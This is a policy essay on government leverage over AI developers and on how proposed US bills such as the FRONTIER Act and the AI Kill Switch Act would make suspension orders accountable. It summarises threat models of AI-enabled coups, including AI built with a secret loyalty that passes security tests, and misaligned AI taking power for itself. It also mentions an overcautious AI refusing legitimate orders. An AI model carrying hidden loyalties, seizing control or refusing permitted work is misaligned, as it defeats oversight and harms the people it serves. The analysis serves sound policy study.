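In 2024, various South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. A leader whose orders went to AI systems might not meet such resistance. To avoid it, officials would persuade a developer to remove its limits on how its AI is used, transfer work from people to that AI, and then give it an order that those people would have refused.

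Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" in every AI contract would remove the developers' own limits. An unlawful order would still breach the contract, but it might never come to light, because government contracts often forbid the developer to keep any data. Some lawful uses are also disturbing. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Dario Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those records into a picture of any person's life.

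The newsletter Platformer reports that federal agencies scan the social media posts of visa holders and permanent residents for speech the administration considers hostile, and use that speech as grounds for deportation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says the agencies could not do this at scale with human review alone. A shortage of staff limits what a government can do to its critics, and AI weakens that limit even if no one has refused an order. Nothing suggests that the agencies turned to software because their staff had refused to read the posts.

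Congress and the courts can still restrain the agencies, although secrecy makes this harder in military and intelligence work. A Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, but the department could rescind it at any time. A developer can also refuse to supply AI for certain uses, but this safeguard would disappear if the developer gave in to keep officials' favour.

### AI-enabled coups

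The best-known analysis of the extreme case is *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Coup leaders have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow their orders, and civil servants must keep working the next morning. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI much more capable than today's could remove that need in any of three ways:

- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
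- Someone who builds AI gives it a secret loyalty, so that it passes security tests and later acts for that person.
- A small group has exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking.

Government leverage would help with each of these to a different degree.

| Condition for a coup | What government leverage could supply | What would still be missing |
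|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader replaces soldiers and officials | A developer that drops its limits on use | AI reliable enough to run an army, and time to replace the people |
| A secret loyalty | Pressure on a developer to build one in | Engineers who keep quiet, and audits that find nothing |
| Exclusive access to superhuman AI | Early access for officials and delays for others | A lead long enough to overpower everyone else |

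Leverage over a developer contributes most directly to exclusive access. Forethought points to the 30-day head start that parts of the government can get under the June executive order. At today's pace of AI progress, a month of exclusive access to a somewhat better model would not let anyone overthrow a government. That lead would matter much more if AI improved as quickly as the super-exponential case assumes.

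Leverage is least useful for creating a secret loyalty. An official would have to ask a developer's engineers to build it, and any of them could tell a journalist. A senior person at the developer might need fewer accomplices.

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, has since argued in an article that the risk from ordinary government use of AI is about as important as the risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Making AI obedient would not help if the person giving the orders were planning a coup. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson suggested building AI that follows the law and reports suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of simply obeying a president or chief executive.

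Researchers have not settled which laws such a system should follow or how it would recognise a violation. An overly cautious system would refuse legitimate military orders, which the Pentagon says it fears from Claude. A leader could also use a false legal opinion to get round a system that was too trusting.

A reader discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong raised the further danger that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it without human checks, making it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This would make a coup more dangerous, but it also gives a would-be dictator a reason to hesitate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar show how a coup could happen without most people's cooperation. Its likelihood depends heavily on how capable AI becomes and how fast governments hand work over to it.

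### The case that companies are the greater danger

A government may misuse its leverage over developers, but a developer beyond the government's control could be worse. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can overrule one, but neither voters nor outside shareholders can remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If Anthropic alone had AI powerful enough to defeat an army, government leverage might be the only way to restrain it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that five companies already control the foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many other products depend.

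In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders call the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They argue that these companies want to capture the value of entire industries, including software, law, teaching and medicine, and use their money to win political support.

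Their most concrete example is Saline township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people. Local officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement, and construction is going ahead. A lawsuit is a legitimate way to challenge a refusal, but a small town has far less money to defend its decision than these companies have to contest it.

Companies also spend heavily on national politics. Technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden both blame the administration's weak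 response to AI hacking on its closeness to the industry. A donor may be seeking protection from officials or influence over them, and the size of the donation doesn't show which.

Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that if AI is that powerful, the United States cannot tolerate a private company that builds it and insists on independence. In his view, the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive. Thompson doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, but he would rather the government held that power than Amodei.

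Wiblin replies that predicting how a powerful state will behave is different from justifying that behaviour. He adds that a government afraid of privately owned superweapons would regulate every developer and ask Congress for new laws, instead of punishing one company over a contract. This is a good answer about the Pentagon's motives, but it leaves open Thompson's larger question of who should control a developer if its models become as powerful as Amodei expects.

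Schneier and Sanders themselves give one of the better reasons to doubt that any single company currently holds decisive power. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they describe the best models as basically commodities that perform similarly, with open and Chinese competitors only a few months behind. A company in that position can still lobby and push down wages, but its customers can leave, and it has no army or police.

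The danger from companies would grow if one developer pulled far ahead. The country would have more need of officials who could restrain that developer, but those officials would also gain more from controlling it.

### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half the stock of AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that the government would have voting shares and equal representation on each board, so that it could block decisions that hurt citizens. They think there are better ways to achieve the plan's goals, but they do not reject it outright.

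OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a much smaller stake of about 5%. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Morin (2026), a newsletter writer citing the Financial Times. His proposal includes similar stakes in the other leading American developers.

A 5% stake would give the government a financial reason to protect those companies from new competitors and from rules that might lower their value, though it would not give officials control. Under the senator's plan, officials could use their votes and board seats to stop a release, without needing an export order. Unless the law kept the board members independent of the White House, the president's allies could influence a model both as its regulators and as its owners.

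In their August essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors abandon them. A national laboratory, overseen by Congress, would develop the models. Local or regional bodies would own the computing centres and run them like water or electricity utilities, with regulated prices. The public could then inspect the models and help decide what they are for. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

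A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would use such agencies for "authoritarian control". This objection is serious for the national laboratory, because a president who could choose its head would gain direct influence over some of the country's best AI, but less so for the computing centres, which would have many owners. Anthropic's record share sale suggests that the collapse the two expected is not close. Their July proposal for "Public AI" carries less risk because it would offer publicly controlled systems as an alternative to private ones, which no one would have to give up.

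### Dispersing power and joining it

A government's leverage over developers disperses power when it increases the number of independent people who can use, inspect or refuse a capability. If the government required every frontier developer to admit several outside testers, no company would be the sole judge of its own models' safety. But if US officials asked developers to withhold a new model from Britain's testers permanently, fewer people could check what the company or the US government said about it. Delaying the British testers' access briefly while American agencies repaired their own systems would do much less harm.

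When officials use their leverage over a developer to gain a capability for themselves, they join public and private power, and the people who should restrain the developer benefit from its strength. Anthropic's promise of computing power for government research is a mild example, since nothing suggests that officials would use that computing power against opponents. A similar deal for surveillance tools would be far more dangerous, especially if both sides kept it secret.

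The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects both purely private and purely government control of AI. According to *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), a summary of his essay, he would rely on competition among many powers and on political norms like the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) likewise argues that the United States should keep control spread among many parties, because an authoritarian rival cannot do the same without weakening its own hold on power.

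The *Bulletin* essay also accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger access to AI that can help make a pathogen. Some capabilities will therefore have to be limited to a few users, but the authority to choose those users can still be divided. A few vetted laboratories could hold such a model while Congress, the courts and testers outside the administration could each see the list of users and challenge it.

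## Rules that would make the power predictable and accountable

Courts, Congress and outside testers can check an official's decision about a model only if the official has to record it, explain it and set a date for it to end. Whether such rules would restrain the power or make it useless depends mostly on how long they take to follow. Officials in other fields already work under similar rules, and their deadlines give a rough idea of the delay.

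The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

| Regime | Chance to reply | Time limit on officials | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Company may see and rebut unclassified evidence | 45-day review, up to 45 days of investigation, 15 days for the president | Judges review the procedure but not the president's decision |
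| US drug approval | Letter listing what the application lacks | Target of ten months after filing for most new drugs, six for priority ones | Ordinary federal courts |
| FASCSA | 30 days before exclusion, unless the need is urgent | None, but a yearly review | 60 days to petition the appeals court in Washington |
| EU AI Act | At least ten working days, unless the need is urgent | None for a restriction | Two months to sue in the EU's courts |

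Thirty days' notice would be too long for a jailbroken model, but FASCSA and the EU rules both let officials act first in an emergency. American drug law lets the health secretary suspend an approved drug immediately on finding an "imminent hazard" to public health, but the secretary must then offer an expedited hearing and can't delegate the decision. Joseph Califano used this power in 1977 to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to fatal lactic acidosis.

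### The bills before Congress

Two U.S. House bills introduced on 23 July would let officials stop a frontier model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including its use inside the company. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a developer to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents.

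| Feature | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by listed routes | A listed incident that has already happened |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary alone | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Written reasons | Preliminary basis at first, full findings in a final order | Explanation in a report to Congress |
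| Notice and reply | Before the order, unless the danger is too close | Petition within 48 hours after the order |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None |
| Courts | Only after a final order, with narrow exceptions | Petition within 60 days |
| Similar models | No rule | No rule |
| Congress | Copy within three days | Report, with no deadline |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that one of them, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a November hearing and a December floor vote. Lau and colleagues report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since begun reworking the bill and may go ahead without him. She published a summary of her version on 19 November but had not released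 the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu wants the Kill Switch bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety laws, but says the scope and timing of those laws are uncertain under a Republican president.

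The Remote Access Security Act has got further, passing the House in January. According to Mayer Brown, it would let Commerce's export-control bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. That would remove one of the main legal doubts about the June order without adding any of the protections in the table. Export law also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Passing this bill alone would therefore give officials a firmer legal basis for the same kind of private letter.

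The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with the option of taking 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to deploy a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

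### Published criteria tied to tests

Published criteria stop an official from deciding to punish a company and then looking for a reason. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does this fairly well. A model qualifies if it could contribute to mass harm by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or violent crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The definition can't reasonably be read to cover a chatbot's politics or its developer's dispute with the Pentagon.

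The FRONTIER Act's tests for emergency orders are weaker. Before making a full finding, the Commerce Secretary must apply any methods he has published for judging such a risk. But the Act doesn't require him to publish any for these orders, and if he publishes none, he has no such duty. He may also issue a provisional order without a technical assessment.

The bill excludes information that anyone can find elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". That limit would have hurt Anthropic in June, because its best evidence was that other models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic could still have argued that the general definition covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", but the exception would have made that argument harder.

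The AI Kill Switch Act sets a minimum of ten deaths or $100 million in damage for one type of incident, unintended conduct by the system. It sets no minimum for concealment or for "loss of control", which includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A hostile official might argue that this definition covers an AI agent that misreads its instructions and books the wrong flight.

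If Commerce publishes its tests, developers may train their models to pass them. An examination board handles the same problem by publishing the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. Commerce could likewise publish the capabilities it tests for and the result that would justify an order. It would have to revise both as models improved, and a result just below the threshold would still leave room for judgment. Commerce has shown that it can publish a rule quickly. On 16 November it issued a public interim rule to deal with Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad.

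### The person who decides and the people who test

If the president's staff can influence both the test and the decision, a favoured developer may pass with a model that would have failed if a rival had submitted it. The American testing centre is poorly protected against this. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, say the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

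The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head. In April its director lost the job within days of getting it, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research, which prompted questions from Congress in August. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and an amount Anthropic takes in every 78 minutes at its third-quarter rate. Third Way cited a higher figure of $15 million.

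Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right, since a better-funded centre can do better tests and still hide an awkward result. Nothing reported so far shows that the White House has changed a finding, but without published research, outsiders would struggle to notice if it had.

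The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The Secretary would have to consult this official but could ignore the advice. Congress might prefer a decision-maker whom the president can't easily dismiss, but the Supreme Court made this difficult in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), when it struck down protection from dismissal for an agency's single director.

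Keeping the decision with a cabinet secretary also has a democratic advantage, because Congress and voters then know whom to blame. It is safer to make the testing independent than to make the decision independent. A law could require the centre's technical staff to sign a report, and require the Secretary to attach it to any order even if he disagrees. He could still overrule them, but he would have to explain why. However, testers might become too cautious if they expected to appear before Congress after every mistake.

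### Reasons, notice and a reply

Written reasons make it harder for officials to change their justification later and help other developers see what to avoid. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish each final order with its factual basis, but could redact trade secrets, security details and anything that might endanger the public. Congress could receive the redacted material in a classified annex. A provisional order would need only a preliminary explanation, and the Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order that lapses. Rivals might therefore learn about the most sudden kind of order only from the company that received it, as they did in June.

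Giving a company notice and a chance to reply lets it correct factual mistakes. The Pentagon believed that Anthropic could switch off Claude during a military operation, and the company could have corrected this if it had seen the memorandum. The FRONTIER Act requires notice and an opportunity to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent. In that case, the Secretary must explain the omission in writing and offer the opportunity promptly afterwards. But the bill sets no minimum notice period, so an official could give a company 90 minutes' notice and claim to have complied.

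A developer's right to a hearing may also depend on what it stands to lose. Due process protects people from losing something they already have a legal claim to. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to define what "entitlement" an AI laboratory has and when it begins. A company whose model is already on sale would have a better claim to a hearing than one still waiting for its first approval, unless the law protected both.

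Secret evidence complicates a developer's right to reply. In 2014 the Washington appeals court held in *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence. The FRONTIER Act seems more generous, because at a hearing the developer would get "all information on which the Secretary relied", and the emergency section makes no exception for classified material. An official who feared exposing an intelligence source might therefore leave the best evidence out of the case or avoid using the statute. Officials could more easily follow a rule that let lawyers with security clearances read the classified evidence.

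### Automatic expiry

An order without an end date lets officials keep a company waiting while they ask for more. With automatic expiry, the order ends if officials do nothing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. By contrast, under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can't issue a final order while a developer's hearing request is unanswered, and the provisional order still lapses after 45 days.

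Limiting how long orders last also affects developers that have never received one. Under the earlier estimate for OpenAI's 12-day delay of GPT-5.6, complying makes financial sense if refusing would raise the chance of a 60-day order by more than 20 percentage points. The threshold rises to 27 points for a 45-day order and 86 for a 14-day one. A developer facing only a short suspension could therefore refuse a weak request much more confidently.

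Deadlines can fail in practice. Companies before CFIUS sometimes withdraw an application and refile it, with the committee's consent, because they expect a refusal at the deadline. That restarts the review, which can then last much longer than the limit of about four months. The FRONTIER Act bars a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have changed materially. But a 90-day final order can follow the first, and the Secretary may renew it any number of times on a fresh finding. He could also issue a new provisional order against the developer's next model just before its launch.

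Expiry could let a dangerous model return because the testers were slow. That could easily happen with a centre as small as the present one.

### Court review within days

Court review deters officials from issuing orders they can't defend, and this is where the FRONTIER Act is weakest. No court could suspend a provisional order, and no court could examine its legality until a final order had replaced it. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, the developer would never get a ruling. Anthropic's 18 days in June would have fallen entirely within the period before a court could review the order.

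The bill does allow a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It doesn't clearly allow a claim from a developer that accepts the law but says the Secretary used it to punish criticism. Judge Lin upheld that claim against the Pentagon, and it would matter most in the first days. A 45-day suspension would cost Anthropic about $850 million to $3.5 billion, under the same invented assumptions that put an 18-day suspension at $340 million to $1.4 billion.

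The bill is stricter after a final order. It requires the trial court in Washington to set a schedule within ten days, and every court to move the case forward as fast as it can. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go straight to the appeals court but sets no deadline for the judges.

Fast review is also risky, because a judge with a week to read technical evidence may be wrong, and wrongly suspending an order could endanger people. A reasonable compromise is to keep the order in force during the hearing, as the FRONTIER Act does after a final order, and to let the judge lift it early if officials can't show a test result or if there is serious evidence of retaliation. Companies that disobey would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully up to ten years in prison, so few executives would challenge a doubtful order by ignoring it.

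### Similar models and reports to Congress

Neither bill requires officials to treat similar models alike. But American judges usually expect an agency to explain why it treated similar cases differently, and they could apply that principle to a final order under the FRONTIER Act. They could apply it to a provisional order only if a final order followed.

A simple rule would require officials who restrict a model to run the same test on its closest competitors within a week, then either act against those that fail or explain why not. This would expose favouritism. It would also improve security, because attackers can switch to any model with the same weakness. The drawback is more testing, and perhaps more suspensions. If eight other models had failed the test in June, Commerce would have had to restrict nine developers' products or admit that the result didn't justify restricting any.

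Reports to Congress are easy to require and protect mainly against secrecy. The FRONTIER Act's three-day deadline is short enough for a committee to ask questions while the order is still in force, but the committee may do nothing if the president's party controls it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress has also suggested a congressional override, but under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, even with their new majorities of at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Automatic expiry gives Congress more protection because it ends an order without a vote.

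### The June order, day by day

Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2025 with short deadlines for each of these features. An urgent order could take effect at once but would lapse after 14 days unless a test result supported it. Officials could seek only measures connected to the danger they had found.

| Date in June 2026 | Under the model statute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 | Order takes effect. Commerce gives Anthropic the evidence, one page of reasons and the conditions for lifting it | Anthropic receives a letter with no specifics and disables both models |
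| Monday 15 | Congress has a copy. Anthropic replies with its tests of other models | The government has not published its legal basis |
| Thursday 18 | The testing centre reports on the flaw and on competing models, and publishes a summary | Four House members write to ask for the facts |
| Monday 22 | A judge rules on any request to suspend the order | Both models are still restricted |
| Friday 26 | The order lapses unless test results support a renewal | Commerce frees Mythos 5 for listed organisations |
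| Tuesday 30 | Any renewed order continues until Anthropic meets its conditions | Commerce lifts the controls |

If the centre had confirmed Anthropic's account, Fable 5 could have returned on 18 June, 12 days before Commerce lifted the controls. That would have avoided two-thirds of the loss, or roughly $230 million to $930 million on the earlier assumptions. If it had found that the method also worked for more dangerous requests, the order would have stayed in force until a better classifier passed the test. Anthropic might then have waited longer than it did, but rivals would have known which weakness to look for in their own models.

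Mythos 5 would have needed its own finding, because the reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce might have believed, for example, that a hostile group could reach Mythos 5 through the flaw, but it would have had to say so in writing. Without such a finding, the organisations defending computer systems would have kept their access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's promise of computing power for government research could not have been one of the conditions, because it wouldn't have repaired the flaw.

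The statute would not have prevented the first six days of losses. It also depends on a testing centre being able to examine one flaw and several competing models in that time. The existing centre probably could not do so reliably without more staff, even though it was already familiar with the safeguards.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have changed less. Commerce could have stopped both models on the same afternoon, and the provisional order could have lasted until 27 July. Anthropic would have received a preliminary explanation and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have received a copy by 15 June. But the department would have had 30 days to decide any hearing. The bill would make its emergency power the only way officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, so he could have argued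 that he could still use export law. A judge would have had to decide whether foreign military intelligence was his real reason.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied, because researchers had reported a flaw and no incident had occurred. The Act might also not cover the July breach of Hugging Face, which prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests.

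### When the danger is real

In June the severity of the flaw was in doubt. Procedure is harder to defend when a model really can help a novice shut down a city's water supply. Suppose testers find such a flaw on a Friday, and each day of open access carries a 1% chance of an attack that would cause $20 billion of damage. Suspending the model would cost its developer $50 million a day.

A strict 30-day notice rule would leave a 26% chance of an attack before officials could act, and a rule of ten working days (two weeks) would leave a 13% chance. Advance notice is therefore the only protection that an emergency law has to let officials skip. Officials can send a page of reasons and a copy for Congress after the order takes effect, so neither requirement need delay it.

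Officials could also act without being certain how bad the flaw is. If they think there is only an even chance that it is as bad as it looks, the expected damage from each day of access is $100 million, twice the cost of suspension. On these figures, stopping the model is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 25%. This supports letting officials act on incomplete evidence, and also replacing their guess with a test result within days.

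If the testers need three weeks, a 14-day order will expire while the danger remains. The law could let a judge extend the order a week at a time if officials show that the tests are under way, so that the people who issued the order don't also decide whether to prolong it. Officials might also hesitate to act because they fear an embarrassing reversal. Congress could reduce that fear by protecting them from personal liability for honest mistakes and by treating the early withdrawal of an order after a good test as a success.

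Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so all of these rules would have to apply before release, when a delay does less harm to safety but loses more sales. The American AI Security Act lets a release go ahead if the review is late. That is fairly safe for a model that its maker can still switch off, but it would be reckless for an open model that might help someone make a pathogen.

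### Objections

Every draft still contains vague terms. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and the underlying risk must be "foreseeable and material". Developers' general safety measures must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can calculate that balance precisely for a model that might cure a disease and might also help start an epidemic. Tests can narrow disputes to a few questions, such as whether a model completed an attack, but someone still has to decide whether the result is bad enough to meet the standard.

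Judges may also accept whatever officials tell them about national security. The Washington appeals court asked only whether the Defense Secretary's decision was reasonable, and the FRONTIER Act would have judges ask whether a final order is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which is a similarly lenient test. The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the department's own hearing, but he can choose the hearing officer. Congress could put the burden on the government in court as well. Some judges would still defer to officials, but a signed test report would give them firmer evidence than an official's prediction.

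The industry might capture the testers. Under the bill, each of the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess its safety measures. A developer could prefer a lenient assessor, much as banks paid the rating agencies that overrated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. To guard against this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, and an assessor would lose its licence if models it had approved proved unsafe. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress's auditors would also report every year on the assessors' independence. These precautions are sensible, but only a handful of companies will need assessors, so losing one client could ruin a small firm. The government's own testers face a milder version of the problem if they rely on staff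 lent by developers, as Anthropic has offered to do.

Formal rules might also push officials towards informal pressure. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because of a request, which has no expiry date or right of appeal. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or change a model in writing and report it within three days, and penalise those who don't. Employees could help enforce this rule by reporting unrecorded requests. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the FRONTIER Act, points out that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft. An employee could still lose their job for reporting a safety incident through the bill's confidential channel. A separate whistleblower bill has been in committee since May 2025.
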